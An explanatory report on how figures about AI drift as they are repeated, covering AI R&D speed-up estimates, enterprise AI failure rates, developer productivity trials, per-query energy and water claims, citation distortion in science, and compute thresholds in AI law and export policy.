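KSL's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, keeps the original verb and almost the exact number. It attributes the claim to Anthropic but omits that the rating came from Anthropic's models.

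### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The debate about self-improving AI is mainly about speed, and METR provided the first detailed outside check of that speed in November 2026. Its team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

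Doubling the pace is an increase of 100%, and if AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone would make the pace about 1.8 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's "less than twice" and is far below 45 times. The estimate is rough. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The summary that introduces the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only "around twice as quickly", without the range or the restriction to well-defined tasks.

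METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, and much of it was open to several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

Staff surveys don't easily settle how much of a company's work AI does. In May 2026 METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR accepted the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

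A later estimate, that the model Claude Mythos made employees about four times as productive, met similar doubts. Anthropic thought the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research argues that people working five times as fast would probably be enough. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress, so the fourfold figure is either inflated or measures something other than working speed. The main question is how much AI progress depends on researchers' labour and how much on computing power, which faster researchers don't create.

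### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, which develops technology that lets AI agents find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025, the project's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI.

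The number depends on a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them to successful use | 40% | 5% |
| Success among those that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The last row follows from the two above it. The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5%, even the 40% that never looked at a task-specific tool and another 40% that looked but never tried one. A quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded, compared with four in five of those that piloted a general chatbot.

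The researchers also defined success strictly. Users or executives had to have noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for a return about six months after the pilot. A tool that saved only a little time, or took a year to produce a return, could therefore count as a failure. The researchers called their figures "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. If the 5% is based on the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

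Fortune's headline in August 2025 was that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, but the report's 95% figure was for organisations, not pilots. The report's chart implies a 75% failure rate for organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, so the drift ratio is 1.3. The headline implies a 5% success rate, one-fifth of the 25% implied by the chart. In the same report, tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. These rates are inconsistent with a 95% failure rate for pilots in general.

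Surveys published in 2026 have much larger samples. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, asked 4,454 chief executives, and 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. Only 12% reported both. The 56% figure is the closest match to "no return", and it gives the 95% an error ratio of 1.7. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covers almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, and more than 80% of all firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Even if every firm without AI was among those reporting no effect, at least 70% of the firms with AI reported none.

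The report was right that most companies had little to show for their spending, but it understated how many had something to show. Neither survey counts failed projects, so we leave the error ratio for the popular claim about pilots blank. Both surveys also rely on what executives believe, which is another weakness.

### Did AI slow programmers down by 19%?

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial that showed how much people's beliefs can differ from measurements. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

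Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

Many people cited the result as proof that AI makes programmers slower. METR had warned against that reading, because these developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well and had less to gain from AI help than newcomers would. The AI models in the study are also long out of date.

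METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and described the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

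Taken alone, the later results are compatible with no effect. METR nevertheless thinks they understate the benefit, because AI had become so useful that some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Between 30 and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most. METR has been changing its methods in response.

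The best available evidence indicates that AI now speeds developers up, so quoting the 19% slowdown as current gets the direction of the effect wrong. The size of today's speed-up is unknown, so the error ratio is blank. The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between the change in speed developers perceived and the change measured has held up better. It is a reason for caution with every survey of AI's benefits, including those from 2026.

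### What the publishers gain

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high figure. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in the original filing as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. A rising share of AI-written code and AI-led research suggests to investors that this plan is working. The same figures support Amodei's call for a slowdown, so Anthropic can use them both to attract investors and to warn governments. A company can be sued for false statements in a share offering, which is some reason to believe the 90% figure, but people can still misunderstand a figure that is true.

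NANDA, by contrast, has an interest in finding that existing tools perform badly, because that strengthens the case for replacing them. In its report, NANDA blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't remember or learn from feedback, and recommended networked agents that do, which are the kind of technology it develops.

METR takes donations and studies the danger that AI research will speed up out of control, so evidence of acceleration makes its work look more urgent. It still published its most quoted result on programmers, which suggested a slowdown. When it assessed Anthropic, it depended on the company for access and had to accept its redactions.

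## How do figures change as they are repeated?

A figure about AI can spread widely without changing. Fortune and others repeated the *Washington Post*'s exact figure of 519 ml of water per email. The details readers need to judge such a figure, including who estimated it, how uncertain it was and what it covered, are more easily lost.

### A count of 100 news articles

The most direct evidence comes from Luccioni and colleagues, who searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and sorted 100 articles published by 11 April 2025.

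| What the article contained | Articles |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a web search | 53 |
| Another precise figure for a query | 22 |
| Only totals for data centres | 11 |
| Related topics, such as DeepSeek | 8 |
| A call for caution or transparency | 5 |

The first two groups are the 75% of articles that, according to the researchers, gave a figure for a query without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. The researchers suspect that the figures in the second group's 22 articles also came from 3 Wh, restated as a comparison with light bulbs or households. The rows add up to 99, so the published breakdown leaves out one article.

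The search phrase selects articles about energy, so 53% is not the share of all reporting on AI that repeats the claim. Google's ranking determined which 100 articles appeared, and one researcher did the analysis. Each article seems to belong to only one group. If so, an article that gave the 3 Wh figure with a warning had to go in one group or the other, and the 75% may be too high.

The count is better evidence of missing caveats than of error, because 3 Wh may have been a reasonable estimate when some of the articles appeared. The count was also made before Altman and Google gave lower figures, so it can't show what journalists write now.

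### The bottle of water, from 2024 to 2026

Masley has listed outlets that repeated the *Washington Post*'s claim of 18 September 2024 that one email uses a bottle of water. According to his list, TechRepublic, Tom's Hardware and Water Education Colorado repeated it the next day, and Futurism did so on 21 September. The British magazine *Engineering & Technology* followed in November. Snopes, a fact-checking site, repeated the claim in January 2025 in an article explaining AI's effect on the environment.

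Business Energy UK repeated the figure in January 2026, and *Newsweek* and Katie Couric Media repeated it in February, 17 months after the original article. By then Altman and Google had both published figures more than 1,000 times lower, though these apparently covered only cooling water.

Masley collected only articles that repeated the claim, so his list shows how long it lasted but not how common it was. At least one of his dates is wrong. He dates Fortune's article to 12 February 2025, but the page is dated 9 January 2025 and, according to the page, an earlier version appeared on 23 September 2024.

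That article, *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* (Thier, 2025), kept the number the same but changed its context. The January headline connected a four-month-old story to the fires then burning in California, but the text doesn't mention the fires. Thier also attributes all the water to cooling data centres. Cooling accounts for only about 13% of the 519 ml, or 68 ml, under the formula behind the estimate, and power stations account for the rest.

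The article also changes the group in the *Post*'s national total. It says that if "one in 10 U.S. residents", or 16 million people, had ChatGPT write an email each week, this would take more than 435 million litres a year. A tenth of US residents is about 34 million. The total is roughly right for 16 million (16 million × 52 × 0.519 litres = 432 million litres), so the error is in the description of the group. Anyone who recalculated the total from "one in 10 residents" would get more than 900 million litres.

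### Caveats and ranges

Researchers have studied this kind of change more closely in other fields, where citations make it easier to trace. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, followed the claim that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land surface, which has never had any evidence behind it. They found it in 76 peer-reviewed papers:

- At least 12 stated it as a certainty instead of an estimate.
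- 17 changed the number, to anything from 6 to 10%.
- At least 18 changed what it measured, for example from the area that lichens dominate to their abundance or diversity.

Twelve of 76 papers (16%) dropped a caveat. If claims lost their caveats at that rate with each retelling, and nobody restored them, about half of the claims would have lost theirs after four retellings.

People sometimes add caveats when they repeat a figure. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. The study counted every direct or indirect chain of citations as a "citation path", so if A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C). A hedged claim became firm along about 9% of the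 paths, and a firm claim became hedged along about 8%. The overall drift towards certainty was therefore small, although adding "about" to a number does not restore the range its source gave.

People tended to replace ranges with the familiar number. Puy and colleagues found "30–40%" and "up to 40%" both repeated as a plain 40%. Another document reduced its source's 40–45% to 40%, so people don't always choose the most striking figure. The true uncertainty is much wider than these ranges. When the researchers recalculated from the available data, they put irrigation's share of wheat and maize production between 18 and 50%, and its share of water withdrawals between 45 and 90%. Some documents also confused withdrawal with consumption, as *Empire of AI* did.

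In the AI examples, repeated figures tend to move towards the more striking end of the range. Boston Consulting Group's "5 to 10%" of global emissions often becomes "up to 10%", and Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline on the *Post* article that 100 words from GPT-4 use "up to 3 bottles of water". The three bottles probably describe Washington State, where evaporation from reservoirs is unusually high and the Riverside researchers' 2023 estimate per reply was 2.8 times the US average. Multiplying 519 ml by 2.8 gives about 1.5 litres. "Up to" makes the headline defensible, but a reader can't tell that the figure refers to one unusual state.

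### How a guess gains authority

The lichen figure gained authority through circular citation. Vernon Ahmadjian, a leading lichen researcher, mentioned 8% in a seminar in 1974. Douglas Larson, a student at the time and later a co-author of *Scientific telephone*, repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in print in 1987, without saying where it came from. In 1995 Ahmadjian published the number in the journal *BioScience* and credited Larson, apparently unaware that it was his own. Drotos and colleagues found that 35 of the 76 papers cite Larson and 32 cite Ahmadjian. Anyone who checked both would find two experts in agreement, although both statements trace back to Ahmadjian's 1974 remark.

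The 3 Wh figure gained authority in a similar way. The International Energy Agency and the Electric Power Research Institute both printed 2.9 Wh in 2024. A journalist could then cite either institution, and the two looked like independent confirmation, although neither had measured a ChatGPT query. Luccioni and colleagues name the American broadcaster NPR and the journal *Nature* among those that later quoted the estimate.

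*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) measured how much the spread of a claim can depend on a few publications. It examined the belief that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. In a network of 242 papers and 675 citations, one review article that reported no data of its own on the question lay on 63% of the citation paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%. For randomly chosen papers, the equivalent shares were 2% and 8%.

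Greenberg also found that a hypothesis came to be cited as fact without new evidence. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Across the network, 27 papers made some version of this claim and supported it with 37 citations, 9 of which were to papers that didn't address the timing. The same distortions appeared in successful grant applications, where they sometimes helped justify the funding request.

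He found that between 1996 and 2007 the citations supporting the belief grew sevenfold, but the citation paths grew 777-fold. A paper that cites a popular review adds a path for every chain that already runs through the review, so paths multiply much faster than papers. The 777-fold growth shows how hard it had become to trace the belief back to data, and doesn't mean that 777 times as many scientists held it.

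Later writers then cite the well-known publication without checking what it contains. For the irrigation figures, Puy and colleagues found that 60% of the citation paths for the 70% claim and 80% of those for the 40% claim ended in documents that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

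The most cited source for both claims was Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its figures for irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and have been carried forward unchanged since 1995.

All three studies examined claims with weak support, so they don't show how often citations fail in general. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports a broader check of 306 citations in ecology. Most were sound, but in 7.2% the cited article did not support the statement at all, and in another 11.1% the article could be read in other ways, including the opposite one. The three studies are also observational, so they can't show whether a respected review influenced people or whether they cited it because they already believed the claim.

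### Why corrections lag

A researcher on METR's time-horizon work expects people to strip out the caveats whatever METR does. Research on corrections gives this pessimism some support.

*Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 papers that cited one of three articles criticising the Hawthorne effect, the supposed tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

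| Critical article | Papers that affirmed the effect | Neutral | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 468 | 105 | 40 |

Papers that affirmed the effect outnumbered those that rejected it by almost 12 to 1. In 404 of the 468, the writers cited the criticism as though it supported the effect, presumably because they hadn't read it or hadn't understood it.

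The corrections may have persuaded more than 40 authors. As Letrud and Hernes point out, a researcher who accepts the criticism will usually stop mentioning the effect and so won't be counted. The same applies to AI figures. A journalist who learns that the bottle claim is wrong will probably leave it out, and no search for the claim will find that article. Corrections can therefore change many minds and still be rare in print, where the next writer looks for a number.

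Retracting a paper does not stop others from repeating its claims. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* cites several studies in biomedicine and psychology that found retracted papers continue to attract positive citations.

Contrary evidence may also go unmentioned. In Greenberg's network, four papers with data supporting the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, and six papers with data against it received the rest. That is about 50 citations per supporting paper and 2 per critical one. Nobody had rebutted the critical papers. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* suggests that the imbalance is usually smaller. It found that studies reporting harm from the chemical were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those that found none.

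News is harder to correct than research, because news articles often don't say where a figure came from. Drotos and colleagues found the lichen claim in 37 popular articles, websites and other media, only three of which gave a source. A writer who copied the number from an unsourced article won't see a correction published by the first source. Old articles can also return as new ones, as Fortune's did. Drotos and colleagues also say that a claim spreads most easily if it is plausible, useful and difficult to disprove. Estimates for a chatbot query meet all three conditions as long as companies publish so little.

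A correction can itself be a myth. According to a well-known story, people came to believe that spinach is rich in iron because scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and recorded ten times the true amount. Ole Bjørn Rekdal's paper "Academic Urban Legends" found the story as full of mistakes and unsupported statements as the belief it was meant to correct, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014). Chartered College's *This is the new myth* recounts that Rekdal traced the citations back to a writer named Hamblin, who gave no references. Contamination or a confusion of fresh and dried spinach was a more convincing explanation for the high figures.

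People who tell the decimal-point story think they are fighting carelessness, which may make them less likely to check it. Rebuttals of AI figures need to be checked as carefully as the figures themselves. For instance, SemiAnalysis attributed $1.6 billion in servers to DeepSeek, but that number is no better as the cost of one model than the $5.6 million it was supposed to correct.

### AI systems as repeaters and checkers

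AI summaries of news articles can also introduce errors. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) describes how people misread METR's time-horizon chart. One website's "AI Summary" of the article called METR an MIT research group, presumably because the article appeared in *MIT Technology Review*. The summary did keep the five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and the uncertainty range of 2 to 20 hours.

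A second summary, AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, was less accurate. It described the graph as a bar chart of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve, but the graph actually plots time horizons.

*DeepResearchEval* estimates how common such errors are among nine commercial research tools, which search the web and write long reports. It collected 100 reports from each tool between August and November 2025. A separate AI program then picked out statements it could check, searched for evidence and rated each statement.

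| Rating | Share of statements, lowest to highest tool |
|---|---|
| Right | 59–82% |
| Wrong | 4–15% |
| Unknown, for lack of evidence | 14–29% |

For every tool, the checker found more statements without enough evidence than statements that were wrong. A writer who copies from such a report is so more likely to pick up a claim that can't be traced than one that can be shown to be false. The tasks covered ten fields, from health to sport, and did not focus on AI's energy or water use. The reports date from 2025, so current tools may have different error rates.

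The checker makes mistakes too. Four experts rated 80 of the statements, and their ratings matched the checker's 73% of the time. The researchers re-examined 20 of the disagreements and judged the checker right in 70% of them and the experts right in 30%. They did not re-examine the statements on which the checker and the experts agreed, and both could have been wrong about some of those.

One of these disagreements concerned the statement about DeepSeek's "2,788M" chip-hours. The checker correctly flagged the thousandfold error in the hours but wrongly reported that DeepSeek's paper did not give the $5.6 million cost. The human expert had marked the whole statement as right.

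The checker quoted a sentence from the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The abstract gives the hours but not the cost, and the checker relied on a post on Medium, a blogging site, for the cost. It may not have read as far as the introduction, where DeepSeek states the cost.

In their final review, the researchers ruled the checker correct because of the unit error and did not mention its mistake about the cost. The 70% therefore measures how often the checker reached the right verdict, and some of those verdicts may come with false explanations. Someone who trusted this explanation would correct the chip-hours but also repeat the false claim that DeepSeek never published a cost.

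## Where have these figures entered law and policy?

Lawmakers have used figures about AI most directly as thresholds, amounts of money or computing above which a developer has extra duties. Lawmakers choose a threshold rather than estimate it, so it has no error ratio, but it can go out of date as the models above and below it change. People have mostly used figures for energy, water and DeepSeek's training cost in arguments about policy, and the decisions that followed usually had other grounds.

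### Lines at $100 million and 10^26 operations

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans, yearly audits and incident reports from developers of the largest models. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The definition gives no source for the $100 million. A questioner had suggested the same amount to Altman for GPT-4 in 2023, but that may be a coincidence. The 10^26 FLOP threshold matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted.

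| Rule | Computing | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
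| RAISE Act, New York, first version | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million to train | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended version | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

European law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can apply the label to models below the line or move the line. Under the two state laws, developers who meet both the computing and revenue lines have heavier duties, and those who meet only the computing line have to publish a simpler report on each model. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), both laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

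Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because of its thresholds, though he disputed neither number. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models may prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold, so he could accept computing as a test in a law with lighter duties.

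SB 53 has no training-cost threshold. A California State Assembly committee first added a threshold of $100 million in annual company revenue to spare small start-ups, and a later Assembly analysis gives the threshold as $500 million. The history of both Californian bills therefore includes a $100 million figure, as a training cost in one and as annual revenue in the other.

### What the New York law counted as cost

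The first version of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines compute cost unusually clearly, as the price of the final training run at average published American cloud rates. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers almost the same expenses, so although it misled people about the cost of developing the model, it would have been roughly the right figure for this law.

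Whether GPT-4 falls above or below the $100 million line depends on how its training cost is defined. Its final run would have cost about $80 million at rental prices. Altman's figure of "more than $100 million" may also include experiments and staff.

The act also had a $5 million threshold for models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The bill's text applies this threshold only to distilled models, although Cooley describes it as part of the general test for large developers. DeepSeek's $5.576 million would have just exceeded it, and the bill dates from two months after the DeepSeek shock. But the text doesn't mention the company, and the threshold would have applied to V3 only if DeepSeek had distilled it from a model that itself exceeded 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. The amended text from the New York State Senate drops both dollar thresholds.

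### How a fixed line ages

SB 1047 would have covered only models above both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost, and cheaper computing changes which threshold matters. DeepSeek's main run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, so any model above the computing threshold would also be above the dollar threshold. If the price of computing halved, 10^26 FLOP would cost $80 million, and the dollar threshold would exempt every model below about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The bill would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but it adjusted the dollar threshold only for inflation, so that threshold would have risen even as computing became cheaper.

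As training budgets grow, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold each year. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model took around 10^26 FLOP, so some leading models are now above the American threshold and others below it, while all of them are well above the European one.

Better methods let capable models fall below both thresholds. If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, as the estimates cited by Patel and colleagues suggest, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. An early version of SB 1047 anticipated this by also covering any model likely to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024, according to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Legislators removed that clause when they added the $100 million test. The clause would have remained useful longer than a fixed number, but developers would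 have found it harder to know in advance whether the law applied.

SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether its definitions are out of date. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays in place unless the legislature changes it.

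### DeepSeek's cost and Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* puts the loss in market value at $593 billion, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Mok gives $589 billion and Fortune (2025) roughly $600 billion. The shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss.

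The $5.6 million figure was already a month old, so it can't explain the timing by itself. DeepSeek had launched its free assistant the week before, and by that Monday the app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. Shares in AI companies had also just risen on news of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. But cost was central to investors' explanations. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an investment firm, said that if DeepSeek's method was better, the world might need fewer chips, power stations and data centres.

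The cost of one training run was a poor basis for that forecast, because the American spending investors had in mind paid for whole data centres. Cheaper models can also increase demand for chips. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) pointed out the next day, in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, that lower prices could lead people to use AI much more.

President Trump made a similar comparison. Mok quotes him as calling DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry but also "very much a positive development", because companies could get the same result without spending "billions and billions".

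### Did DeepSeek show that export controls had failed?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. After DeepSeek's success, some commentators argued that the controls had failed, or that they no longer mattered because a leading model needed so few chips.

Sheehan and Winter-Levy thought DeepSeek weakened the hope that the controls could stop China from training any leading model. They thought the controls could still serve the more modest aim of slowing the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces, because serving billions of people takes far more computing than training one model.

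Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, addressed the argument before a subcommittee of the House Science Committee on 8 April 2025. In *DeepSeek*, he found "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies. The 2022 rules banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia got round them by slowing only the connections, which it could do quickly by blowing fuses on finished chips. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the 12 months before then exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy in that period.

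Allen called it "wrong" to conclude that leading AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. He told the subcommittee that nobody could fairly compare the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend. He made a small mistake in saying that the $5.576 million figure excluded the fine-tuning after the main run, because DeepSeek's table includes fine-tuning in that figure.

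The government kept the controls despite the argument that they had failed. CyberScoop reports that several experts at the hearing advised it to keep imposing new restrictions. That same month the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Nvidia's exports, the first such step under Trump, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). A House committee report on DeepSeek from about the same time raised the company's use of controlled chips and the risk to American leadership in AI. Officials had been considering further limits since at least January, so DeepSeek may have strengthened the case for them without being the original reason.

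### The reaction to Kimi K3

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Liu (2026) describes it in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that performed close to the latest American models and revived doubts about America's vast spending on AI infrastructure.

The market fell far less than it had over DeepSeek. Nvidia fell 2.21% that day and the Nasdaq index 1.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026), compared with 17% and 3.1% on 27 January 2025. K3 can't explain all of the fall, because ten of the eleven sectors in the S&P 500 index lost ground and the decline in chip shares had begun earlier. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) reports that they "continued to slide". Liu adds that analysts expected demand for computing to keep rising.

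In Washington the dispute was about access to chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). The American government also says Moonshot rented time on foreign cloud services, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). New York had removed its line for distilled models four months earlier.

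In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips as well. Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The size of the deal supports Allen's view that Chinese developers still need many advanced chips, although the money may have covered much more than one training run. Feith (2026) made the same point in Senate testimony in June, citing statements from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, that a chip shortage is their main constraint.

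### Electricity and water in official decisions

In 2024 the IEA repeated the inflated figure of 3 Wh per query, but the main forecasts of electricity demand are based on equipment shipments and supplies. The figure can therefore mislead readers without affecting plans for the grid.

Rules on who may connect a data centre to the grid, and who pays, depend on local capacity and prices. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires developers of sites that need 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar connection requests elsewhere in the state. This addresses the double counting that inflates queues for grid connections. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission ordered large new data centres in one company's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Neither rule requires an estimate of how much electricity a chatbot reply uses.

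British officials gave advice based on a mistaken idea of AI's and data centres' water use, though they cited no figure. During the drought of August 2025, the National Drought Group, which includes government agencies and water companies, suggested that people delete old emails and pictures because data centres need "vast amounts of water" for cooling.

By a rough calculation, deleting old email saves very little water. If a 20-terabyte hard drive draws 10 watts, the email company keeps three copies of everything, and servers and cooling double the electricity, storing one gigabyte of email takes 26 Wh a year. At Google's rate of about 1 litre per kWh, that uses 26 ml of cooling water. According to the same list of tips, a leaking toilet can waste 200 to 400 litres a day. People would have to delete more than 7,000 gigabytes of email to save as much water in a year as repairing one toilet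 saves in a day. The error ratio is blank because the officials gave no amount. The drought was real, and the advice to fix leaks was sound.

A Chilean court based its decision about Google's plan for Cerrillos on local conditions. It ordered Google to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer, and Google then halted the plan, Undark reports. *Empire of AI*, which contains a thousandfold error, came out in 2025, after Google had dropped the plan, so the error can't have influenced the decision.

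Lobbyists in the United States use national comparisons, which can be accurate but irrelevant. In late 2025 more than 230 environmental groups warned Congress that data centres threaten the country's water security. An industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, had argued that data centres use less water than America's golf courses.

The golf comparison holds for the country as a whole. Undark reports that 16,000 courses can each use 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day. The low end comes to about 580 billion gallons a year, or 34 times the 17 billion that data centres used directly in 2023. If on-site water is 13% of the total, as Li and colleagues estimated, including the water used by power stations raises the data centres' total to about 130 billion gallons, still less than a quarter of the golf figure.

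But the Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day, more than the top of the range for a golf course. Koomey told the magazine that officials have to judge each proposal by that site's design.

Better figures for each site would help with that, which is an argument for water-reporting bills like California's, whichever side the data would favour.

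### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

The newest proposal would base limits on a measure of ability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

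perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens of a text. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A limit based on perplexity would avoid one weakness of the 10^26 line. If a developer trained an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing, its perplexity would still show how well it predicts.

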